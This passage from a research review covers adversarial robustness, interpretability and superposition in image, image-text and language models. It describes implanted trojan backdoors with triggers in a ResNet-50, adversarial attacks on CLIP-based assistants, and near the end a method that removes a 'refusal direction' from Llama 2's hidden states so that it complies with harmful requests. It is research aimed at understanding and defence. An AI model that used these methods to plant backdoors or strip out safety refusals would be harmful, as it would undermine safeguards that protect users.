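In the same way, they found that the robust network associated white sharks with the bars of diving cages. Changing a photograph of a coral reef towards "tiger shark" added a shark, but changing it towards "white shark" added only a grid.

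The watermark result is good evidence of usefulness because an explanation led to a correct prediction about other networks. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) extends the idea by using a robust network to help people check every ImageNet category for misleading features, and reports that leading standard models share these features. A robust network can thus help find flaws in a dataset even if nobody plans to deploy the network. But it can reveal only the flaws it has learned, so its counterfactuals will probably miss any patterns a standard network relies on that are too faint to survive an attack.

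These discoveries came from experts inspecting images, and controlled tests with other users are rare. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) found only a handful of papers that had tested image counterfactuals on users. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), Goyal, Wu and colleagues taught people to tell bird species apart, and those who also saw counterfactuals did better. Their method replaces part of one photograph with part of another, so the changes come from real images and cannot be adversarial noise. People can therefore benefit from counterfactuals without a robust network.

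### Predicting what a unit responds to

Feature visualisation adjusts an image to activate one unit of a network as strongly as possible. Engstrom and colleagues used it on a robust network and got recognisable images. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether such images help people predict what a unit will do.

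Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that had the opposite effect. They decided which of two new photographs activated the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time. The examples were either feature visualisations or real photographs. The experiment covered about 84 units in each of nine networks, one of them a robust ResNet-50, and at least 63 people completed the task for each network and type of example.

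People did substantially better with feature visualisations of the robust ResNet-50 than with those of the standard one. The robust network also significantly outperformed every other network tested this way except GoogLeNet. That exception may be weak evidence about GoogLeNet's units, because researchers had developed the visualisation method mainly on that network. The test did not include feature visualisations for the two vision transformers because there was no accepted way to make them for that type of network.

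Real photographs helped people much more than visualisations did, even for the robust network. With photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. If adversarial training had made the units themselves much easier to understand, people should have done clearly better on the robust network with photographs too. The gain therefore seems to come mostly from the visualisation method working better on a robust network. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that no design or training method they examined made individual units easier to interpret.

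The test was also easy, because the two new photographs came from the extremes of each unit's responses. When the researchers used slightly less extreme photographs for two non-robust networks, accuracy with visualisations fell almost to chance. They did not run this harder test on the robust network, so it is unclear whether its advantage would hold.

### Finding implanted flaws

A more demanding test is whether a tool can help people find a fault they do not know about. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built such a test by retraining an ImageNet ResNet-50 on data that included a few altered or mislabelled images. This implanted 12 trojans, which are hidden rules that make a network give a particular wrong answer when an image contains a trigger.

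Four triggers were small pictures pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as the texture of jellybeans. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which could make the network answer "cicada" when it appeared in a photograph. The researchers knew the triggers, so they could score each tool by whether people found them.

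They tested nine methods that synthesise images to reveal what a network responds to, seven existing and two new. For each method, 100 people looked at its images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together. No single method helped people pick correctly more than half the time on average, and none worked when the trigger was a visual style. Combining all nine gave the best score, but not by a significant margin.

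The task was easier for saliency maps because the researchers used images that already contained a pasted trigger. Even so, most of the 16 methods were little or no better than a simple edge detector at showing where the trigger was. Only one, which covers parts of the image in turn, consistently beat the edge detector.

Casper and colleagues' benchmark does not compare how the tools perform on standard and robust networks. They used ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ResNet-18, and report no adversarially trained versions. Some of the best tools in the benchmark have "robust" in their names, but the word refers to synthesised patches that still fool the network after changes such as resizing.

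To fill the gap, researchers could implant the same triggers in matched standard and robust networks and give people the same tools for both. They would need to keep up adversarial training while implanting the triggers, because ordinary retraining can remove robustness. They would also need to check that each trigger worked equally well in both networks, since a more strongly learned rule is probably easier to find. Even then, a good result might not carry over to natural faults. Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn trojans especially strongly, which may make trojans easier to find.

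### Whether interpretability and attacks can be separated

The most successful tools in the trojan benchmark came from research on adversarial attacks. This fits a broader argument that interpretability and adversarial attacks are parts of one subject. Training for either robustness or interpretable gradients tends to improve the other. If people can use their explanation of a network to design an attack that works, that is evidence that the explanation is correct. An attack that people can describe also shows something the network responds to. Both kinds of research look for harmful behaviour that ordinary test data would not trigger.

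If Ilyas and colleagues are right about standard networks, researchers should put more effort into training networks to be robust and interpretable from the start, and rely less on explaining standard networks after training.

The evidence for the first part is uneven. Robust networks clearly have more informative gradients, which improves tools that depend on gradients. The experiments with late-layer maps and real photographs showed little or no benefit for tools that don't depend on gradients.

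Critics of the pessimistic conclusion argue that adversarial examples may instead arise from superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. If so, adversarial examples could be common even if every feature were meaningful to people, and researchers might be able to understand a standard network by separating its features.

Defenders of the pessimistic view reply that deep, narrow networks have proved more robust than shallow, wide ones, even though a narrow layer has to pack more information into each unit. The critics answer that two networks with the same features and the same total number of units should have similar amounts of superposition, whatever their shape. A network's shape is at best an indirect sign of superposition, so settling the dispute would require measuring how much the features overlap.

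## Whether robust training makes features less entangled

If adversarial examples come from features that overlap inside a network, adversarial training should reduce the overlap. Less overlap could also explain why robust networks seem easier to interpret. Experiments on toy models support this idea fairly well, but the evidence from real networks is mixed.

### Three features in two dimensions

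Ilyas and colleagues defined a feature as any function of the image. Researchers who study superposition use the word for a direction in a layer's activations, such as one that represents fur. The layer's activations are then the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is. In superposition, a layer has more features than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other.

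Suppose a layer with two units has to store three features. It can spread them out as three arrows of length 1, each 120 degrees from the others, and read each feature by projecting the layer's activity onto its arrow. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The false readings are called interference, and the network can remove them by treating negative values as zero. But when the first two features are both active, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well only if features are rarely active together. In general, the reading for feature j is

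$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

where a is a feature's strength and v its direction.

Ordinary inputs activate few features, so the total interference from overlapping features stays small, but an attacker can make the interference from every feature add up. If a layer stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, any two typically overlap by about 0.2 or more. Suppose one feature is absent and each of the other 99 overlaps it by 0.2, positively or negatively. An attacker who nudges each of those 99 by 0.05, up or down to match the sign of its overlap, creates a false reading of 99 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.99. That is almost what the feature would produce if it were fully present, whereas nudging the feature itself by 0.05 would add only 0.05. The next layer receives the false reading as input, and the attacker can exploit the overlaps there too.

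### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis tested this explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their toy model compresses 100 features into 20 units and then tries to reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each feature that the model learns adds about 1 to the sum of the squared weights in W, so dividing that sum by the 20 dimensions gives the number of features per dimension. A result above 1 means that the model represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

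A model can store more features when each one appears rarely. Gorton and Lewis varied how rare the features were to produce different levels of superposition across 30 models, then attacked each model with input changes of 10% of the average input's length. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped where features had settled into opposite pairs. They also tested the reverse and found that adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. In a pair of models that they examined closely, the standard one had about twice as much interference as the robust one. The robust models were often harder to attack than their level of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

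For real networks, Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activations with a few features at a time from a large learned dictionary. They applied them to a standard ResNet18 and to robust ones trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because a crowded representation should take more features to describe.

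Attacked images also activated more dictionary features. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. This fits the idea that attacks slightly change many overlapping features at once, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary images might need extra features to describe any unusual activity.

Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not test whether reducing superposition makes a real network more robust, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in one directly. Their ResNet18 results show only how robust training affects an indirect measure of superposition.

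### Attacks that follow the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, did not need autoencoders for their main experiments, because they studied the final step of a classifier, where each category has a known direction w. Overlap is often unavoidable there. ResNet-18, for example, has to fit 1,000 ImageNet categories into 512 dimensions. For a linear network with encoder W_e, they proved that the most efficient ℓ2 perturbation for raising category k's score relative to category j's is

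$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

The attack therefore also changes the evidence for unrelated categories, wherever their directions overlap with the difference between the two.

They tested this on artificial inputs that list the evidence for each category, where the correct answer is the category with the most evidence. This let them check that an attack had fooled the network without changing the correct answer. PGD's perturbations matched the formula closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This is expected because PGD follows gradients and the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores. A more informative result is that all 1,000 attempted attacks failed on networks with as many dimensions as categories.

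The overlaps may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When correlations in the data forced different networks into the same arrangement of features, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% when the data did not constrain the arrangement.

The evidence from photographs is less complete. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the last layer of a vision transformer and used the overlap between category directions to predict how an attack would affect categories other than its source and target. One attack that changed the prediction from truck to car also lowered the score for horse and raised it for ship. Across CIFAR-10's ten categories, the predicted and actual side effects correlated at 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. Standard CIFAR-10 classifiers usually have far more than ten dimensions in this layer and still fail under almost every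 attack, so overlap between category directions cannot be the only cause. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

Another of their experiments complicates the autoencoder evidence. They strengthened weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, without narrowing any layer. The number of directions in which the representation varied fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Activity that varies in few directions should be easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct, even though its features may overlap more. Better reconstruction alone therefore doesn't show that robust networks have less interference.

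### Which features robust training drops

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) used the same kind of toy model to test which features disappear. Of the 100 features, 30 were strong, with values multiplied by 6, and 70 were weak, with values multiplied by 0.2. The weak features stood for the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels in the study, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels.

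Elimadi concludes that robust training reduces superposition because the network drops non-robust features and so has fewer features to store. This would connect two seemingly competing explanations, one about which features a network learns and the other about how it stores them.

However, the design made this result very likely. When each feature is active 10% of the time, about three strong features are active at once, each with a value near 5.7. An attack of 10% of the input's length is then just under 1, roughly five times the full value of an active weak feature. No model could reconstruct the weak features reliably under such an attack, and ignoring them adds little error because their values are so small. Non-robust features in photographs may be faint too, but they help a classifier identify the object, whereas this model only has to copy its input. Elimadi acknowledges that the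 toy features are an approximation and that real networks still need testing.

### When robust training adds features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also increase the number of features. They measured this with sparse autoencoders. If p_i is feature i's share of the total activity across many inputs, the number of effective features F and the amount of superposition ψ in a layer of N neurons are

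$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

Four features with equal shares count as four effective features. If one has 70% of the activity and the others have 10% each, they count as about 2.6. In a layer of two neurons, ψ would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. Values above 1 mean the features have to share dimensions. In toy models with known features, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the true amount of superposition.

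They then trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with and without PGD attacks.

| Network and task | Effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Two categories | Up to twice as many |
| Ten categories | Up to 60% fewer |
| One-layer networks with 8 units | Fewer, however simple the task |
| One-layer networks with 512 units | More, even with ten categories |
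| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, late layers | Up to four times as many |
| ResNet-18 at a quarter of its width, late layers | Little or no increase |

Bereska and colleagues conclude that the effect of robust training depends on how hard the task is relative to the network's size. A network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while a network without spare capacity has to drop some features. This could explain why their results differ from those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet18s had to learn 1,000 categories instead of ten. But the studies also used different measures, and both measures depend on how well an autoencoder recovers a network's features.

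The increase is also weaker evidence against the superposition explanation than it seems. By Bereska and colleagues' definition, features have to overlap only when a layer has more effective features (F) than neurons (N). The changes they report are relative to each network's starting point, and a layer of 512 neurons that went from 100 effective features to 400 could still keep them all separate. To refute the explanation, researchers would need to show that interference itself rose while the network became more robust.

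### Whether ordinary networks are tangled at all

All of these studies assume superposition, the idea that networks pack unrelated features together when they lack the capacity to represent them separately. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata helped produce the best-known evidence for superposition, which came from the image classifier InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet), but now thinks researchers misread it. For example, one neuron seemed to combine unrelated features for cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to a Newsroom America report (2026) on the essay, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both.

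When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with modern changes to its architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. The network's size and training data stayed the same, and the neurons became interpretable without adversarial training. Neurons in smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixtures of unrelated ones. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately. Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on what counts as one function and how much weak activity is included.

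Two later studies partly support this view. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examined both what activates a language model's neurons and what they add to its output. One neuron responds to both a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel, which seem unrelated, but in both cases it adds the name "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in another language model have a single dominant role, but that some mix unrelated ones. Owen Lewis, a co-author of the second study, had previously argued that superposition causes adversarial examples.

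Critics doubt that this makes whole networks easy to understand. In the news report, Chris Potts of Stanford describes Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need for each word or word fragment to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

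The neuron findings do not refute the superposition account of adversarial examples, because interference should be rare on ordinary inputs even if that account is correct. An attacker looks for combinations of features that almost never occur in ordinary text or photographs. A neuron that mixes concepts in 1% of ordinary cases could do so far more often under attack. Measuring how often neurons mix concepts on adversarial inputs would be a better test.

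Features might also overlap in one part of a network but not in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in a transformer's residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, but not in its MLP neurons. Gorton and Lewis trained their autoencoders on the outputs of whole stages of ResNet18, not on the neurons inside them. If Linsefors is right, robust training could reduce overlap in these shared representations even if features already overlapped little in individual neurons.

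### Separate features and human features

Interference depends only on the angles between features and on which features are active together, not on what they represent. A network could store the number of bright pixels in an MNIST digit at right angles to every other feature, so that it causes no interference, and still use it to misclassify a thickly drawn 1 as an 8. The V-shape neuron detects a single shape, but people do not put cats and cars in the same category because of that shape.

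The features a network drops may include details that people use, so having fewer features does not make it more human-like. Bereska and colleagues suggest that where robust training adds features, richer and more human-aligned ones may be replacing shortcuts, but they did not test this with people.

Gorton and Lewis suggest that robust networks are easier to interpret because they have less superposition, so each neuron can represent a single concept. Zimmermann and colleagues' results with real photographs provide little support for this, but their study used only the extremes of each unit's responses, where even a unit that responds to several concepts may seem to respond to just one.

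## Whether the link holds in image-text and language models

Most of the networks discussed so far assign images to a fixed list of categories, but many newer AI systems match images with text or process text alone. Robust training makes some image-text models judge similarity more as people do, but it can make them worse at recognising objects. There is less evidence from language models, partly because text has no clear equivalent of an image change too small to see.

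### Two ways to make CLIP robust

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. Training moves each image's embedding closer to that of its caption and away from those of other captions. To classify an image, CLIP compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "A photo of a dog" and picks the closest.

Training CLIP is already expensive, and Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, put the extra cost of adversarial training at five to ten times as much computation. Most researchers therefore take an existing CLIP model and briefly fine-tune its image encoder. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, compare two methods. TeCoA is ordinary adversarial training on labelled ImageNet photographs. The score for category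 k is the cosine similarity between the image and that category's phrase t_k:

$$L_{TeCoA} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

FARE uses no labels. It trains the encoder to give an attacked image the same embedding that the original encoder gave the unaltered image:

$$L_{FARE} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi_{orig}(x) - \phi(x+\delta)\|_2^2$$

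Because FARE keeps embeddings close to the originals, the new encoder can replace the old one in a larger system without retraining the other parts.

### Agreement on similarity

Croce and colleagues tested these encoders on two collections of human judgements, in which people chose which of two images looked more like a reference image. NIGHTS uses synthetic images that differ in features such as pose, colour, shape and number of objects. BAPPS uses small patches of photographs with distortions. The table shows how often each network made the same choice as people. All the robust versions had a budget of 4/255. The DINO image encoder learns without text, so TeCoA does not apply to it.

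| Encoder | NIGHTS, standard | NIGHTS, FARE | NIGHTS, TeCoA | BAPPS, standard | BAPPS, FARE | BAPPS, TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 85.1% | 91.1% | 91.0% | 69.1% | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 90.6% | 91.9% | 68.3% | 74.1% | 74.0% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B | 87.2% | 90.6% | 92.3% | 68.2% | 74.0% | 74.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 81.7% | 87.2% | 89.1% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 74.0% |
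| DINO ViT-B/16 | 90.2% | 90.9% | – | 71.5% | 74.4% | – |

Every robust encoder agreed with people more often than its standard version. The FARE results make it unlikely that further training on ImageNet alone produced the gain, because without adversarial perturbations FARE's loss would be zero from the start and the encoder would not change.

An encoder that met FARE's target exactly would represent unaltered images as the original encoder did. Agreement with people rose because the new encoder did not fully meet that target, presumably by losing some sensitivity to details that people ignore. This result is some of the clearest evidence for the view that robust training removes patterns people do not use.

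Encoders that already agreed well with people gained less. DINO matched people 90.2% of the time on NIGHTS before adversarial training and gained only 0.7 points, so the training may mostly correct a weakness in CLIP's similarity judgements that DINO does not share. On BAPPS, all the robust encoders ended between 73.2% and 74.4% regardless of where they started, a range that may be close to the noise ceiling.

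Fine-tuning on the human answers in NIGHTS removed most of the difference. The standard ViT-B/32 then reached 94.8% and the FARE version 95.3%. For ConvNeXt-B, the standard version was ahead by 0.1 points. On this task, adversarial training seems to partly substitute for human similarity data.

Better agreement on NIGHTS did not improve performance on every task that depends on similarity. Croce and colleagues also used the encoders to detect pornographic images by finding the most similar image in a labelled set. Fine-tuning the FARE ConvNeXt-B on NIGHTS lowered its accuracy from 92.2% to 85.0% on pornographic images and from 88.6% to 78.4% on safe ones.

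Croce and colleagues suggest that robust features are more closely related to meaning, citing robust networks' preference for shape. Lower sensitivity to fine detail might also explain much of the gain. Researchers could test this by blurring the images before giving them to standard CLIP.

### Images reconstructed from CLIP's embeddings

Robust CLIP encoders also produce recognisable inversions. When Croce and colleagues inverted the embeddings of photographs, standard CLIP produced noise, while the robust encoders recovered the subject, colours and layout, and sometimes small lettering. Repeating the inversion from different starting points mostly changed the subject's position or flipped the picture horizontally, differences that people would consider minor.

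CLIP can also be used to generate images from a phrase instead of a photograph. With a robust encoder, this produced recognisable features of famous people and paintings, although the images looked less realistic than those made from photographs. FARE trained on ImageNet photographs without captions, so CLIP had almost certainly learned these subjects earlier. Robust training apparently allowed this method to bring out what CLIP had already learned. But Croce and colleagues judged the images mainly by eye, and in earlier metamer experiments, people could not always name what a robust network's images showed.

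### Recognising difficult photographs

The same fine-tuning made CLIP much worse at recognising some photographs. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that standard ResNet-50s got wrong. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) put human accuracy on them at about 90% in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*. ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions and settings. Wang and colleagues report the following results without an attack.

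| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, standard | 75.5% | 70.8% | 68.9% | 59.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, TeCoA | 74.9% | 19.8% | 39.6% | 54.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, FARE | 70.8% | 23.7% | 43.9% | 56.7% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, standard | 72.8% | 46.5% | 59.9% | 59.6% |
| ΔCLIP ViT-H/14, robust from the start | 74.8% | 46.1% | 63.3% | 68.3% |

FARE with a perturbation budget of 4/255 raised ViT-L/14's agreement with people on NIGHTS by 5.5 points but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-A by 47 points. Judging which of two pictures looks more like a third, as NIGHTS requires, is evidently a different ability from naming an object in a cluttered or unusual scene, as ImageNet-A requires.

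The loss may come more from the narrow fine-tuning data than from robustness. ImageNet is far smaller and less varied than CLIP's original training set, and Wang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on it causes overfitting. They instead trained ΔCLIP on adversarially perturbed images from the start, using about a billion image-text pairs. It kept much more of its accuracy on difficult photographs and correctly classified 60.0% of ImageNet images under an attack of 4/255, compared with 35.4% for FARE and 42.5% for TeCoA. It also did better than either standard model on sketches, which would be expected if it relied more on shape. However, ΔCLIP is larger than the other models in the table and used different data and captions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training.

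*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) also suggests that data matters. Adversarial fine-tuning on web images with their real captions made CLIP more robust than earlier methods did, but using the same kind of loss on ImageNet did not.

People can read the word "dog" on a sticker and still see that the sticker is on a cup. Jia and colleagues tested several families of image-text models, including standard and robust versions of CLIP, on 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading labels. The robust versions averaged 31.6%, below standard CLIP. SigLIP2, a family of image-text models trained with a different loss and different data, did best overall in the study's tests.

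Wang and colleagues found that ordinary pixel perturbations used to attack their most robust assistant began to look like readable words. A person could understand what such an attack was doing, which is rarely possible with a standard network, but would not usually rename the object because of the word. A perturbation can therefore be meaningful to people without changing their answer as it does the model's.

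Similarity judgements and accuracy scores do not show where robust CLIP's category boundaries lie. The blended images that Reznik and colleagues made would be a good test of this, because CLIP can classify them without retraining and matched standard and robust encoders already exist.

### Assistants with robust encoders

Vision-language assistants such as LLaVA pass the output of an image encoder, usually CLIP's, to a language model that answers questions about the image. Developers can make the encoder robust once and then swap it into the assistant, as *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) does. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) instead trained the assistant with an encoder that had already been adversarially trained on web-scale data.

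The results include a caption score, which measures how closely the assistant's description resembles captions written by people and can exceed 100. In the other task, the assistant answers questions about writing in a picture, such as the name on a shop sign.

| Image encoder in LLaVA | Captions, no attack | Captions, attack of 4/255 | Reading text, no attack | Reading text, attack of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
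| Standard CLIP | 126.5 | 3.6 | 44.1% | 0.0% |
| CLIP with FARE | 117.3 | 35.1 | 33.4% | 9.7% |
| Robust ViT-G, web-scale training | 110.4 | 76.6 | 24.3% | 14.5% |

The robust encoders gave far better captions under attack, but their captions for unaltered photographs were less like those people write. The decline was especially large for reading text, which often depends on fine detail that robust networks tend to use less.

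Malik and colleagues fitted a linear map from several robust encoders to CLIP's embeddings. How much robustness the encoders kept depended on the amount of adversarial pretraining. The large encoders kept their robustness, while two smaller ones trained only on ImageNet lost much of theirs.

Wang and colleagues also attacked the images while teaching the assistant to follow instructions. This improved robustness when the assistant used ΔCLIP, but training collapsed when it used standard CLIP. The assistant trained this way with ΔCLIP described objects that were not in the picture less often than assistants with FARE or TeCoA encoders. This makes it more accurate, but researchers would have to compare its remaining mistakes with human ones to show that it sees images more like people do.

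### What counts as a small change in text

A pixel value can change by 4 levels out of 255 without anyone noticing. Text doesn't allow such small changes because it consists of discrete units called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Readers can usually see any change to a token, so what matters is whether the change alters the meaning.

For text, a common substitute for a pixel budget is the Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of characters (or tokens) to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. It measures changes in meaning poorly, since changing "cat" to "car" and changing "cat" to "catt" both have a distance of 1, but only the first produces a different word. Attacks that replace whole words usually try to preserve meaning by choosing words with similar embeddings, but they often fail. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both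 Domains*, cite one such method whose developers found that 56.5% of its attacks changed the meaning.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore used single-character changes to train CLIP's text encoder. Their objective is a version of FARE for text, with f as the text encoder and S as the original sentence:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{S':\, d_{Lev}(S,S') \le k} \|f_{orig}(S) - f_\theta(S')\|_2^2$$

The attack tries a space at each of 50 random positions and keeps the position that changes the embedding most. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one that changes it most. Changes that create a new English word are not allowed, so "cat" may become "catt" but not "car".

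On a news classification task, training with this rule raised accuracy under a one-character attack from 44.5% to about 63%. Training without the rule also made the text encoder more robust, but CLIP's ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.7% to 65.5%, probably because the encoder learned to ignore differences between real words. Tramèr and colleagues found the same kind of problem in images, where robust training can make a network ignore changes that people consider decisive.

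Robust text encoders also allowed better inversions. Starting from random tokens, Abad Rocamora and colleagues searched for text whose embedding matched that of a hidden caption. With ViT-L/14, the search recovered 34.4% of the caption's words from the standard encoder and 46.4% from the robust one. Two larger models showed similar gains. The word order was mostly wrong in every case, so the result is better evidence of which words an embedding contains than of whether the encoder understands a sentence as a reader would.

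Single-character changes are only a small part of the changes that readers ignore. A reader may treat two paraphrases that share few words as equivalent, and two nearly identical sentences as opposites because one contains "not".

For larger language models, researchers usually avoid the problem by perturbing the token embeddings that enter the first layer or the hidden states in a later one. These values are continuous, so PGD works as it does on pixels. But a perturbed embedding usually corresponds to no real word, so people cannot read it. Robust image networks were expected to become more human-like because they learn to ignore changes that people ignore. That argument assumes people can perceive the perturbed input. When they cannot, there is less reason to expect a language model to become more human-like, though it might still become simpler or more orderly internally.

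### A matched experiment on GPT-2

In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) tested whether adversarial training makes a language model simpler. Elimadi further trained copies of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on the same billion tokens in the same order. One copy received ordinary training. The others also trained on token embeddings perturbed by a ten-step PGD attack. The limit on the perturbation's size ranged from 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length.

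The main comparison used the most robust copy that passed a check for gradient masking. An attack raised the standard model's loss by 1.64 and the robust model's by 0.36. On a simple test, both still correctly completed sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" (the answer is "Anna") more than 99% of the time.

Elimadi then trained sparse autoencoders on one layer of each model. Reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust model, a small difference but consistent across three training runs of the autoencoders. During the name test, 1,196 dictionary features were active at the relevant positions in the robust model, 26% fewer than the 1,612 in the standard one.

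A model with fewer active features might still combine them in a complicated way, so Elimadi also looked for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's internal connections that can reproduce a behaviour by itself. The method ranks all 32,491 connections by their estimated importance, keeps the top k, and gives the rest the values they would have if the two names were swapped. Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour survives:

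$$F(k) = \frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k) - Y(\text{corrupt})}{Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupt})}$$

Here Y is the correct name's score minus the wrong name's score. If Y is 4 for the full model and −4 when the names are swapped, a circuit with a Y of 2.4 has a faithfulness of (2.4 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 80%.

| Faithfulness | Connections needed, standard model | Connections needed, robust model |
|---|---|---|
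| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The standard model seems to do most of the task with a small core of connections and the rest with thousands of minor ones. The robust model needs more connections to reach 70%, but few additional ones after that. Elimadi counts a circuit as faithful only if it reaches 85%, so the first two rows compare partial circuits. The counts are also approximate, because the search tried only certain sizes.

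A nearly complete account of the behaviour would therefore involve examining about 6% of the connections in the robust model, instead of 49%. This advantage at 90% and 95% appeared in all four robust models that passed the checks, and again when Elimadi repeated the experiment with a different collection of text.

The result covers only one task on which the models performed equally well. On a second task, choosing a later year than the one in the prompt, the robust model scored 0.442 and the standard model 0.671, so some of the robust model's simplicity may come from lost ability.

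No person judged the features or circuits, so the experiment measures simplicity, not agreement with people. Earlier experiments on superposition have the same limitation.

### Latent adversarial training and refusal

Developers have a more practical reason to perturb language models internally, which is to make them refuse harmful requests even when the requests are worded unexpectedly. Latent adversarial training, which Stephen Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024, perturbs a model's hidden states while training it to behave well. Hidden states represent more abstract information than the input does, so the perturbations may imitate failures that developers have no examples of.

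Such training may change a model's concept of harm or only its tendency to refuse. Some researchers think ordinary safety training changes what a model does but leaves most of its internal processing alone. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, looked for internal changes in three versions of Llama 2 7B. One had only its original safety training, another also had adversarial training on token embeddings, and the third had latent adversarial training at the fourth layer.

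They gave each model 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions and subtracted the average activations for the harmless ones from those for the harmful ones. The result is a "refusal direction" r. They then removed this direction from every hidden state x, with r scaled to length 1:

$$x' = x - r\,(r \cdot x)$$

If x is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), so the model can no longer use whatever the first number represented. The table shows how often each model still refused 520 harmful requests after its own refusal direction was removed. The last column shows the share of the variation in the differences between paired harmful and harmless instructions that lay along two directions.

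| Training | Still refused | Variation along two directions |
|---|---|---|
| Original safety training | 20.4% | 54% |
| Adversarial training on embeddings | 38.1% | 49% |
| Latent adversarial training | 16.9% | 74% |

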